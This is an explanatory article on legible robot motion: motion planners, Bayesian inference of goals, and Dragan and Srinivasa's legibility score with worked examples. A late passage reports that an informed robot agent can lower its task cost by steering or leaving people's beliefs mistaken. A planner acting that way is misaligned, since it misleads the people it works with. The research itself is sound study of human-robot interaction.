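# Legibility of robot motion: why planners that optimise only the task ignore the people watching

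## How does a robot plan a motion, and how do people read it?

The legibility of robot motion is how easily a person watching a robot can tell what it is about to do. It is a topic in human-robot interaction, the field that studies people and robots working in the same space. It combines two older fields, motion planning (how a machine computes a movement) and the psychology of how people explain the movements they see.

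Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot in a laboratory, using four coloured cups and colour-coded bins of ingredients. The robot reached for a cup, and the person had to fetch the ingredients for that cup. When two cups stood close together, the early part of the arm's path looked much the same for either one, so the person could guess and start fetching, or wait until the hand had almost arrived.

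### What a motion planner computes

At any instant, a robot arm has a configuration, which is roughly a list of its joint angles. A trajectory assigns a configuration to every moment of the movement, so it fixes the timing as well as the route. Infinitely many trajectories would take the arm from rest to a cup. A planner has to discard the ones that would cause a collision and then choose among the rest.

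Constraints rule out motions in which the hand passes through the teapot or the elbow bends past its stop. A cost function ranks the rest by giving each a number, lower being better. For reaches across a table, Dragan and colleagues used half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement. A hand that covers one metre in two seconds, at a steady half metre per second, has a cost of 0.25. If it covers three quarters of the distance in the first second and the rest in the next, the cost rises to about 0.31. A detour that lengthens the path to 1.2 metres, covered at a steady speed in the same two seconds, has a cost of 0.36. Without obstacles, the lowest-cost motion is therefore a straight line at a steady speed. (The robot does this sum over joint angles, so the hand may travel in a slight curve.) In practice, the line between constraints and costs is blurry. Dragan and colleagues treated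 obstacles as soft constraints, so a collision adds a penalty to the cost instead of being forbidden.

Many planners look only for functional motion, which reaches the goal and avoids collisions, and don't optimise it. Dragan (2015), in the thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, identifies this with the piano mover's problem of getting a bulky object through a cluttered space without bumping into anything. For an arm with many joints, a common method is to try random configurations and attach each one to the nearest branch of a growing tree if a collision-free link exists. When a branch reaches the goal, the planner has found a path. Dragan and colleagues then trimmed the path to remove some of the waste, but the motion could still be peculiar, with the arm twisting into unnatural poses and seeming to head for the wrong cup until the very end. A straight, efficient reach is also functional,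 but functional motion doesn't have to be efficient.

A trajectory describes where the robot should be, but the computer has to send commands to the motors. Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing those commands. It uses a model that predicts the robot's next state from its present state and a command to look for the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that a computed trajectory depends on an assumed starting state, model and set of constraints, and that the robot may meet an unexpected load or a moving obstacle during the movement. If someone slides the cup ten centimetres to the left while the arm is on its way, the rest of the plan still leads to the cup's old position.

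Model predictive control, or MPC, deals with this by planning a short way ahead and replanning often. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle in which the robot measures its state, computes the best sequence of commands over a limited horizon, carries out only the first command, then discards the rest and starts again. A robot that looks two seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second computes twenty commands each time and uses one. Replanning lets the robot react to whatever has changed since the last measurement, and with a well-chosen horizon the result can come close to that of a plan with no end point. Poor sensing, bad predictions or slow computation can still make the robot behave badly.

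MPC suits robots that move among people, because people rarely stay where a plan assumed they would be. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, use it for a wheeled robot that has to pass pedestrians in a hallway. The functional part of their cost is a weighted sum of human safety, efficiency and obstacle avoidance. A separate model forecasts where the pedestrians will walk from their and the robot's recent motion, so this part of the calculation treats people as bodies with predicted positions.

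### How people infer goals from movement

Someone watching the arm has the planner's problem in reverse, because they can see the movement but have to infer the goal. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, distinguish two inferences that people constantly make about one another. The first goes from action to goal, as when you see a friend busy in the kitchen, assume they are making coffee, and expect a cup of coffee to result. The second goes from goal to action, as when you know your friend is making coffee and expect them to go to the tap and then to the kettle. In real life people combine the two. If your friend reaches for the tea bags instead, you revise your guess about the goal.

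In both inferences, the evidence fits more than one answer. A person who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. In the other direction, the same goal can be reached in many ways, and an effective plan for making coffee could start with planting a coffee bush. People choose an answer by making assumptions, much as human vision assumes that light comes from above to tell whether a surface bulges or dips.

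People's assumptions about actions come partly from memory, because the same action had a certain result last time. People can also put themselves in the actor's place and ask what they would be after if they moved like that. Csibra and Gergely think both methods are useful among humans, but they are harder to apply to an unfamiliar robot, because the observer has no history with it and has very different joints. The observer can still use what psychologists call the principle of rational action, the assumption that an agent pursues its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that children already use this principle at the age of one. Under this principle, a hand that arcs over a bottle is plausibly going for the cup behind it, but the same arc over an empty table is puzzling because nothing is in the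 way.

The observer's assumption is usually right for living things because, as Csibra and Gergely note, biological systems tend to conserve energy. A robot moves efficiently only if its planner makes it do so. The random-tree planner can easily violate the assumption, while a cost-minimising planner will mostly satisfy it, provided its cost function resembles what the observer considers efficient.

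Studies of infants suggest that people extend this way of thinking to machines from an early age. Flatebø, Tran and colleagues (2024) reviewed 29 studies of young children and robots in *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*. From about six and a half months, infants could identify the goal of a humanoid robot as it moved towards a destination, and they were sensitive to whether it took the most efficient path. They did not attribute goals to a featureless box. This second result looks less solid than the first, because in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008) children of the same age did attribute a goal to a moving box once it slightly varied its approach while staying efficient, so a face does not seem to be necessary.

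By 17 months, children also anticipate where a reach will end. Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Infants' Prediction of Humanoid Robot's Goal-Directed Action*, showed thirty infants videos in which either a woman or a humanoid robot reached for one of two toys. On average, the infants looked at the right toy 0.73 seconds before the hand reached it, for both the woman and the robot. Only 14 of the infants saw the robot, though, and its head turned towards the toy while its arm moved, so the arm may not have been their only clue. Bare mechanical arms seem harder to read. In earlier studies that Manzi and colleagues summarise, ten-month-olds anticipated where a human hand would go but not where a mechanical one would.

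### Bayes' rule and inverse planning

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for changing one's mind in the light of evidence, turns this kind of reading into arithmetic. The observer wants to know the robot's intent, which in the tea scene means the cup it is going for. The observer's belief is the set of probabilities that he or she assigns to the possible intents. To update it, take the probability that each cup had before the arm moved, multiply it by how probable the observed movement would be if that cup were the goal, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, where the upright bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to":

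P(cup | movement) ∝ P(movement | cup) × P(cup)

Suppose the observer initially considers the two cups equally likely. The arm moves forward midway between them, as it would for either cup, so the observer's belief stays at 50–50. Then the hand drifts to the right. If this kind of drift occurs in eight out of ten reaches for the right-hand cup and two out of ten for the left-hand one, the probability of the right-hand cup rises to 80%. If the observer had known beforehand that three in four orders use the left-hand cup, the same drift would have raised the probability of the right-hand cup to only about 57%.

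The probability of the movement given the cup is hard to estimate directly, because nobody keeps statistics on how hands move towards cups. The principle of rational action offers a way around this. If observers expect roughly efficient behaviour, a movement is more probable for a given cup the more efficiently it gets there. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) made this into a working model of human judgement. The observer in the model mentally runs a planner for each candidate goal to see which goal would best account for the steps so far. The observer assumes that the agent usually takes the best available step and occasionally a worse one, and a single parameter sets how often this happens.

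They tested the idea on sixteen people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes containing three marked goals, A, B and C. The viewers were told that the dot was an intelligent alien. At chosen points the animation paused and they rated how likely each goal was. While the dot followed what was essentially the shortest path to both A and B, viewers gave the two similar ratings. Once it took a step past the wall towards one of them, viewers could tell which goal it was heading for. In some mazes the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot walked round the wall anyway, viewers rated B less likely well before the dot had turned towards any goal, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

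The model that best matched people's average ratings, with a correlation of 0.97, allowed the dot to change its goal on the way. A version with one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82. A crude rule that used only the dot's latest step reached 0.96, because in most of the mazes the latest step and the whole path point to the same goal. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that people take the earlier path into account. Better evidence comes from a small set of mazes with a gap, in which the latest steps fitted A and B equally well. Viewers still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because the dot had gone the long way round.

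Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, applied inverse planning to robots. The observer in their model assumes that the robot has one fixed goal. This simplification is probably harmless for a single reach towards a cup, because the robot has chosen the cup before its arm moves. It would be riskier for a robot that runs errands around a building.

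### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan and Srinivasa pair each of the two inferences with a property of motion. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's intent quickly and confidently, and supports the inference from action to goal. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and supports the inference from goal to action.

"Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion" explains its two terms through handwriting. A note left for a friend is legible because the writer takes some care over the letters. In a diary, the same person writes out of habit, with as little effort as possible. The result is predictable, because a friend who opened the diary would expect that scrawl, but it might be hard to read.

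The word "quickly" is important in the first definition because any reach reveals its goal once the fingers close on the cup, and by then the person fetching the ingredients has gained nothing by watching. A legible reach reveals the goal early enough for that person to use the information. A robot can measure legibility with a formula built on Bayes' rule. Whether a single motion can be both legible and predictable is a separate question.

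The tea experiment includes situations where each property is useful. Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups for the first two orders and the two back cups for the last two. On the first and third orders, they had to work out from the arm's movement which cup of the pair it was reaching for. The reach was harder to read on the third order because the cups were further from the robot and closer together. On the second and fourth orders, only one cup of the pair was left, so participants knew the goal before the arm moved and only had to see whether it moved as expected.

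## Why does a task-optimal planner ignore the people watching?

A task-optimal planner picks the motion that minimises an objective function covering only the task: time, effort and collisions. For the tea robot, that meant a straight, steady reach, which was hard to interpret when two cups stood close together. The planner calculated this motion correctly, but its designers had included nothing in the objective function about the person waiting to fetch the ingredients.

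The planner compares motions only by their cost, which depends on physical quantities such as joint speeds and distances to obstacles, and not on what an observer believes. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) notes that the reward functions most common in AI planning likewise depend on the state of the environment and not on what anyone believes about it. (A reward is a cost with its sign reversed.) If two motions have the same cost, the planner therefore has no reason to prefer the one that leaves the observer certain of the goal over the one that leaves them guessing.

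Suppose a teapot stands between a robot arm and two cups, and the robot has to reach the right-hand cup. The routes to the left and right of the teapot are equally long. If the arm goes left, the left-hand cup looks like the goal for the first half of the reach. The planner gives no weight to this confusion, so it takes whichever route its search finds first. If the left-hand route is even a millimetre shorter, the planner takes it every time, however much it confuses the people watching.

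Typical planners favour short, efficient paths. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes these paths as predictable but potentially hard to interpret for someone who doesn't know the goal.

Goyal and colleagues tested the effect of the missing term with a hallway robot that minimises a functional cost plus a legibility cost. They had 45 people walk past the robot under five versions of its planner, one of which set the legibility cost to zero. With that version, people changed speed more abruptly than they did around the three versions that signalled a passing side. Participants also rated the robot's competence at 5.05 on a nine-point scale, against 5.66 and 5.75 for the two versions that adapted the side to the person. One complained that the robot was "almost always in my way". The fifth version signalled which end of the hallway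 the robot was heading for and did no better than the version with no legibility cost. People could already see which end that was, so a term for the observer's belief helps only if it concerns something the observer needs to find out.

*Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) similarly concludes, from encounters with a single distracted pedestrian, that good motion by objective measures may not be enough if pedestrians can't read how the robot is avoiding them. One robot used a fixed clearance, and the way it moved aside varied with how close the pedestrian was. Another always widened its path in the same sideways direction, which the paper describes as easier to anticipate.

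### Three ways to represent a person

Robots that work near people usually have some model of them, if only to avoid hitting them. The model may or may not have a place for belief. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, sets out the whole problem as a game between two players and then examines the simplifications that make it manageable. At each moment the robot takes an action a, the person takes an action h, and each of them receives a reward:

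Robot's reward: R(x, a, h; θ)

Person's reward: H(x, a, h; φ)

Here x is the current state of the world, the robot and the person. The symbol θ stands for the hidden facts that determine the robot's goal, including its intent, such as which cup it is meant to pick up, and φ stands for the corresponding facts about the person. Each player's reward depends on both players' actions, and neither player necessarily has access to the other's hidden facts.

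Dragan gives three reasons against having the robot assume that the person solves this game perfectly. The computation is intractable. If the two rewards differ, the game has many equilibria (pairs of strategies that neither player could improve on alone), and the robot wouldn't know which one the person was using. People also don't make everyday decisions this way. Practical planners therefore leave out parts of the game.

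The most drastic simplification treats the person as a moving obstacle. The robot forecasts the person's path, often by assuming that they will keep their present speed and direction, and plans around it. The person's action h becomes a fixed list of positions, and the planner ignores their reward H, their hidden facts φ and their uncertainty about θ. Frequent replanning updates the forecast, but whenever the robot compares two plans, it still assumes that the person would do the same thing under both. Dragan writes that this makes cars excessively cautious, leaving them unable to merge or stuck at a four-way stop. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting behaviour defensive and opaque.

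A less drastic simplification treats the person as an agent who reacts to the robot. The person's reward H returns, and the robot predicts the action that would serve the person best given what the robot does:

h*(a) = the h that maximises H(x, a, h; φ)

The robot then picks the plan that works out best for itself given this reaction. The predicted reaction now depends on the plan, so the robot can influence people. In one of Dragan's examples, a robot hands someone a mug that has to go on a shelf. People tend to take a mug with whichever grip is comfortable at that moment, even if they have to change it later to put the mug down. The robot therefore holds the mug so that the comfortable grip is also the right one for the shelf.

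The person in the mug example doesn't have to guess, because they can see how the robot is holding the mug. In a merge, the relevant part of the plan hasn't happened yet. The formula for h* still includes the robot's whole planned sequence of actions, as if the driver behind had read the plan before deciding what to do. It leaves out the person's uncertainty about θ, so the modelled person has no need to interpret the robot's motion. A robot using this model can work out how a driver would respond to a lane change three seconds from now, but not whether the driver can tell that the lane change is coming.

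To represent a person who interprets the robot's motion and then acts, the model needs another variable, the person's belief b(θ). The person sees the motion so far, updates this belief by Bayes' rule and chooses an action based on it. The motion then affects the robot's reward both by changing the physical situation and by changing what the person believes and therefore does.

### A merge with numbers

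Suppose a robot car is planning to move into the next lane, where a gap is about to open in front of another driver. Under plan A, the car holds its lane until the gap opens and then moves across, for a penalty of 10.0 (the numbers here are invented). Under plan B, it drifts towards the gap early, which takes slightly more steering and raises the penalty to 10.2. A task-optimal planner that compares only these two penalties picks A.

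The calculation so far leaves out the driver behind. Under plan A, the car looks like any other car staying in its lane, so the driver has little reason to make room and does so with probability 0.5. Under plan B, the drift reveals the car's intent, and the probability rises to 0.9. If the driver closes the gap, the car has to brake and wait for another one, which adds 5 to the cost. The expected cost of A is therefore 10.0 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5, and that of B is 10.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 10.7, so B is better by 1.8.

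Whether the planner can detect this depends on how it models the driver. If it treats the driver as an obstacle, it might assign a 50% chance that the gap closes, but that chance is the same under both plans. If it assumes that the driver reacts and already knows the car will merge, it might assign a 90% chance that the driver makes room, again under both plans.

| How the planner represents the driver | Chance of room, plan A | Chance of room, plan B | Expected cost of A | Expected cost of B | Choice |
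|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.7 | A |
| Reacts, already knows the plan | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10.5 | 10.7 | A |
| Interprets the motion, then acts | 0.5 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 10.7 | B |

The reacting model underestimates the cost of A. It predicts 10.5, but with a real driver who has to guess, the average would be 12.5. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*, describe a related failure between two simulated cars at an intersection. Each car tries to infer how aggressive the other is, but assumes that its own aggressiveness is already known to the other. Each then mistakes the behaviour of a car that is still guessing for that of one that knows, and they may collide.

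### Is the fault in the objective or in the model?

In the last row of the table, the planner chooses the clearer motion even though its cost function still counts only the task. This raises a serious objection, that the other two planners may have failed because they modelled the driver poorly, not because they optimised only the task. On this view, a planner with an accurate model of how people interpret motion would signal wherever it was useful, without being designed to.

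The robots in the 2017 paper communicate because their designers rewarded it directly, but Dragan agrees that, in principle, communication should follow from solving the interaction problem well. Later work shows that this can happen. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, give an informed agent a cost function with two weighted terms, one for the task and one for the gap between its true intent and what the others believe it to be. Even with the second weight at zero, the agent influences its partners' beliefs when this lowers its task cost. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car makes small moves to find out whether another driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. In one crossing, the same moves also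 shift the other agent's belief and lead it to yield.

The practical obstacle is computation, because the robot has to track the world, the person's belief about the robot and how each possible motion would change that belief. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity*, argue that the most general version of this problem is an interactive POMDP, in which an agent with incomplete information must also reason about what other agents believe. Miura and Zilberstein propose a simpler framework because such problems are hard to solve. Computation is less of an obstacle for small problems. Li and colleagues had two robot arms lift a pot together, with one arm unsure which handle the other would take, and computed each action within a tenth of a second. Their method assumes that the informed arm knows its partner's initial belief and how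 the partner updates it, which a robot would not know about an unfamiliar person.

Even with faster computers, the objection would fail in some cases. Someone having lunch at the table next to the tea robot might be unable to tell whether the arm is reaching for a cup or towards her, and pull back her chair in alarm. The robot still gets its cup at the same time and with the same effort. A robot with a perfect model would predict her alarm but have no reason to prevent it, because nothing she believes or does affects the task.

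Li and colleagues model a similar case, in which a human and a robot carry a table and only the human knows the angle at which it should end up. The mathematics is the same if the robot is the one that has to signal. With no weight on demonstrating intent, the human still steers the robot's belief towards the truth when the table has to turn a long way (about 35 to 63 degrees). When the target is about 17 degrees, the table is already near enough that correcting the robot's belief isn't worth the effort. The belief then improves more slowly than when the human ignores the robot's learning, although the pair still does better on the task. An optimal planner can therefore neglect the belief of a partner holding the other end of the table, and attending to someone who isn't involved would help the task even less.

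A defender of the objection could reply that the robot's cost function should include the diner's alarm. That seems right, but it changes the objective, not the model of people. A poor model can explain the merge but not the diner's case, so at least part of the fault lies in the objective the designers chose.

Leaving observers out of the cost function is an instance of a wider problem, the incomplete objective. Dragan observes that a robot's reward function is a person's attempt to write down what the robot should do, and that people are bad at this, as the story of King Midas illustrates. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. A designer who had pictured only an arm working alone would have had no reason to mention observers, so their absence from the cost function is weak evidence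 that they don't matter.

Klassen and colleagues call the resulting harm an epistemic side effect, meaning a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that a robot causes "because it wasn't told not to". It comes about in the same way as the standard example of a side effect, in which a robot breaks a vase because its objective didn't mention vases.

They also show that a robot rewarded for a person's welfare can still endanger them if it ignores what they can't see. In a simulated kitchen, a robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in to use the fridge. The person can't see that the floor is wet, but a sign warns of it. The robot's shortest path knocks the sign over. A robot rewarded only for its own task takes that path, and the person slips and incurs a penalty of 10. A second robot is also rewarded for how well the person will fare, but it calculates this as if the person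 could see everything, including the wet floor. It knocks the sign over too. Only a robot that allows for what the person can and can't observe goes round the sign, which adds a penalty of 2 for the robot.

### Adding a term or modelling more

Designers can add an explicit legibility term to the cost or give the robot a fuller model of the interaction. The two approaches can be made to agree in the merge example. Suppose the probability that the driver makes room equals the driver's belief that the car is about to merge, so the belief is 0.5 under plan A and 0.9 under plan B. An explicit term subtracts some weight w times this belief from the cost. Plan A then has a cost of 10.0 − 0.5w and plan B has a cost of 10.2 − 0.9w, so B has the lower cost if w is greater than 0.5. With w = 5, B's cost is lower by 1.8, the same margin as before.

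The explicit weight is thus a guess at the cost of a misunderstanding. The fuller model calculates that cost for each situation. If the next gap is right behind the first and a refusal adds only 0.3 to the cost, the expected costs are 10.15 for A and 10.23 for B, so a planner with the fuller model stops signalling. A planner with w fixed at 5 still drifts towards every gap.

*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) compares two planners on tasks where a person and a robot share the same reward, but the person doesn't know how capable the robot is. One planner solves the whole game, including the person's changing belief about the robot. The other adds a bonus for actions that reveal the robot's ability. In a simple version, the team has five steps to reach either a nearby block worth 1 point or a distant one worth 2. A capable robot can move towards either,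 while a limited one can only move towards the nearby block. If the starting point is close to the nearby block and the person is only 20% sure that the robot is capable, the best policy is for both kinds of robot to go for the nearby block, so the person learns nothing about which kind it is. Across the simulations, withholding information was optimal more often when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly, because the robot would use up its steps revealing its ability too late to help.

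Their experiments with 43 people supported this. In short driving and block-stacking tasks, teams scored higher with the robot that had no bonus for revealing itself, and people liked the two robots about equally. The result shows that a bonus for clarity can lower a team's score even when everyone wants the same thing. It doesn't show that such bonuses usually hurt, because the researchers chose tasks where their theory predicted that withholding information would work better.

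A different weakness of the fuller model is that accurate beliefs count only insofar as they help the robot. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an informed agent can achieve a lower task cost by influencing others' beliefs than if everyone had known its intent from the start. Such an agent may do best by leaving people mistaken. But when Li and colleagues set the task weight to zero and reward only accurate beliefs, they prove that, for a simplified class of games, a policy exists that shrinks the others' error by at least a fixed proportion at every step.

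Designers can use both approaches. Soltanian and Zhang built an algorithm in which each agent tracks what the other has learned about it, and added a penalty for the squared gap between the other's estimate and the truth. This combination seems the most sensible where a robot has both partners and bystanders. The robot can use the model to work out when a signal would help a partner, and the penalty gives some weight to people whose confusion doesn't affect the robot's task. Someone still has to choose that weight, because the task doesn't determine it.

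### When ignoring observers does no harm

A planner that ignores observers is often adequate. Dragan and colleagues describe purely functional motion as "great in isolation", and a robot in a fenced-off cell has no observers to confuse. The layout can also make efficient motion clear even when the planner ignores observers. In Goyal and colleagues' hallway, an efficient path towards one end is incompatible with heading for the other, so the path that minimises the task cost also best reveals the destination. But that path doesn't reveal which side the robot will pass on, so motion that makes one intent clear can still leave another ambiguous.

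In the tea experiment, an efficient reach was clear enough on three of the four orders, because the cups stood well apart or people already knew the goal. It caused problems on the third order, which was ambiguous, and Dragan and colleagues took their objective measurements on that order.

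## How can a robot calculate what an observer will infer?

To plan legible motion, a robot must put a number on the observer's belief at every moment of a movement it hasn't made yet. Dragan and Srinivasa do this with Bayes' rule and a cost function that represents what the observer considers efficient. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) describes the formula's original use, in which a person steers a robot arm through an imprecise interface and the robot guesses which object the person wants so that it can help. In legible motion, the robot moves and uses the same formula to predict what a person watching would guess.

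### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Call the starting position S, the hand's present position Q and a candidate goal G. Bayes' rule gives

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(path from S to Q | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the observer's starting belief. The other factor is harder to find. Each path the arm could take from S to G has its own probability, and the factor is the share of the total probability held by paths that begin with the piece the observer has just seen.

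This requires a probability for each whole path. An observer who expects efficiency will consider the cheapest path the most likely, but won't be astonished by one that is slightly longer. Dragan makes this precise by supposing that the observer expects paths to have a certain average cost. Many probability distributions have that average. Dragan chooses the one with maximum entropy, which builds in no assumptions beyond the average itself. Under this distribution, a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost C rises:

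P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

A path is about 2.7 times less likely if its cost is one unit higher, and about 7.4 times less likely if its cost is two units higher. Multiplying every cost by a larger number therefore models an observer who expects the robot to be more strictly efficient.

Costs add up along a path, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the piece already seen can be separated from the rest:

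P(path from S to Q | G) = exp(−C(S→Q)) × ∫ exp(−C(Q→G)) ÷ ∫ exp(−C(S→G))

The upper integral adds up all the ways of completing the movement from Q, and the lower one adds up all the ways of making the whole movement from S. A computer can work these out exactly for a dot moving around a small map, but not for an arm with seven joints, which has far too many possible paths.

Laplace's method approximates such integrals. It relies on the fact that the cheapest path and its close neighbours supply most of the total, because the contribution of a path shrinks exponentially with its cost. Near the cheapest path, the method replaces the true cost with a bowl-shaped one that has the same lowest point and the same curvature. Suppose for simplicity that a single number x measures how far a path departs from the cheapest one. The cost is then about c + ½hx², where c is the lowest cost and h measures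 how steeply the cost rises on either side. There is no term in x alone, because the bottom of the bowl is flat. The integral now has an exact answer:

∫ exp(−c − ½hx²) dx = exp(−c) × √(2π/h)

A real path takes many numbers to describe, so h becomes a table of curvatures called the Hessian. The answer is still the exponential of minus the lowest cost, times a factor for the curvature. If the cost is quadratic, such as half the squared speed, this factor is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

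Write V_G(Q) for the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G. The result is

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) × P(G)

The expression in square brackets is the cost so far, plus the lowest possible remaining cost, minus the lowest possible cost from the start. This is the excess cost the robot has already incurred if G is its goal, assuming it moves optimally from now on. A goal with a large excess cost is unlikely.

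Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the calculation is simpler when the same cost function applies to every goal. The cost so far is then the same for all goals and cancels, so only the start and the present position, Q, affect the answer. The calculation therefore gives the same belief whether the hand wandered to Q or went straight there. This is a limitation, since a person might well draw conclusions from the wandering.

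The start still matters, because a simpler rule that picks the object nearest the hand fails when the hand has to pass close to one object on its way to another. The formula can get such cases right, because a hand reaching for the nearer object would have taken a more direct path. The same reasoning explains the mazes with a gap in the wall, where walking round the wall gave the dot a large excess for goal B.

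### The legibility score

The formula gives a belief at one moment, while a planner needs a single number for a whole movement. Dragan and Srinivasa take the probability of the true goal, G*, at every moment and average it with a weight f(t):

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the length of the movement. The weight falls steadily to zero, so the first half counts for three quarters of the score. Suppose one reach keeps the observer's belief in the right cup at 80% throughout, while another keeps it at 60% for the first half and 100% for the second. Both average 80%, but the weighting lowers the second reach's score to 70%. The lower score fits the definition of legible motion, which has to reveal the goal early enough to be useful.

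The hallway robot of Goyal and colleagues still scores motion this way. It turns the belief into a cost by negating it and weighting it by a factor that falls linearly over the planning horizon. Their belief formula divides the cost by λ, which represents the pedestrian's inattention. As λ grows, differences in cost matter less, until the modelled pedestrian considers every intent equally likely.

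### Two goals, worked in full

Put the hand at (0, 0), with one cup at (−1, 4) and another at (1, 4). The right-hand cup is the true goal, and the observer starts with no preference. Let the cost be 2 times the length of the path. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, uses the same formula with path length as the cost, to measure how readable a robot's motion was before a person stepped in to correct it. (Length isn't quadratic, so dropping the curvature factor is a rougher approximation here than for squared speed.)

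Both cups are √17, or 4.123, from the start. The straight path to the right-hand cup passes through (0.25, 1). A bent path goes diagonally to (1, 1) and then straight ahead to the cup. The table compares what the observer would infer at (0.25, 1) and at (1, 1).

| | Straight path, at (0.25, 1) | Bent path, at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Length so far | 1.031 | 1.414 |
| Shortest way on to the right cup | 3.092 | 3.000 |
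| Shortest way on to the left cup | 3.250 | 3.606 |
| Excess cost if the goal is the right cup | 0 | 0.58 |
| Excess cost if the goal is the left cup | 0.32 | 1.79 |
| exp(−excess), right cup | 1 | 0.56 |
| exp(−excess), left cup | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Probability of the right cup | 58% | 77% |

For example, the excess for the left cup on the bent path is 2 × (1.414 + 3.606 − 4.123) = 1.79. The probability of the right cup is its exponential divided by the sum of both cups' exponentials, which gives 1 ÷ 1.73 on the straight path and 0.56 ÷ 0.73 on the bent one.

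The bent path makes the hand look inefficient whichever cup it is reaching for, but much more so if it is reaching for the left one. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* that a path can raise the probability of the true goal by being more expected for that goal or by being less expected for all the others. The straight path is already perfectly efficient for the right cup, so the bent path can only help by being less expected for the left one.

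The bent path is 4.41 long and the straight one 4.12, so the clearer motion is about 7% longer. Part of the gain in clarity comes from timing, because (1, 1) is slightly further along the bent path than (0.25, 1) is along the straight one. If both reaches take the same total time at a steady speed, an observer of the straight path is about 61% sure of the goal at the moment when an observer of the bent path is 77% sure. Over the whole movement, with the weight T − t, the legibility score is about 0.64 for the straight path and about 0.73 for the bent one.

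If the observer starts out believing, as in the earlier example, that three in four orders use the left-hand cup, they would give the right-hand cup a probability of only 31% at (0.25, 1) and 53% at (1, 1). Dragan gives every goal the same probability at the start in the examples, but notes in the thesis that the task and the robot's earlier actions could supply better starting probabilities.

### How exaggeration emerges

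The bent path above was chosen by hand, but a robot has to find such a path itself. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) does this with gradient ascent, which raises a score through repeated small changes. The robot begins with the most efficient path, stored as a list of points. For each point, it calculates which small shift would raise the legibility score most. It then shifts the points a little and repeats the calculation on the new path. A penalty on large changes keeps each step small, and a shift at one point also moves its neighbours, so the path stays smooth.

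With two goals, the push on each point has a fairly simple form:

push at time t ∝ f(t) × P(right) × P(left) × (slope of V_left − slope of V_right)

The slopes describe how the lowest remaining cost to each goal changes as the hand moves. Together they push the point in the direction that lowers the cost of reaching the right cup relative to the left one. The two probabilities make this push strongest where the observer is most unsure, because their product is 0.25 when the observer is split evenly but only about 0.01 when the observer is 99% sure. The weight f(t) strengthens the push early in the path, which is usually also where the observer is unsure.

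For the squared-speed cost, the difference in slopes points directly from the left cup to the right cup, wherever the hand is. Every point between the start and the goal therefore moves to the right, and the straight path bends into a curve away from the wrong cup. Animators call this exaggeration, one of Disney's twelve principles of animation. Here it resulted from maximising the probability of the correct guess, without Dragan and Srinivasa programming it in.

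The same thing happened with the seven-jointed arm of HERB, a two-armed robot. The hand's path bowed visibly to the right within 10 to 40 steps. When the cost is squared speed and there are no obstacles, V has an exact formula, and Dragan and Srinivasa could run the calculation in real time even for this arm. Obstacles usually rule out an exact formula, so the robot has to approximate V. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a crude approximation may be good enough, because an error in V matters only if it changes which path comes out as legible.

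Later researchers have tried to avoid parts of this calculation. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a shift towards learned methods. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the observer's probabilities impractical to obtain directly and uses a substitute.

### What changes the answer

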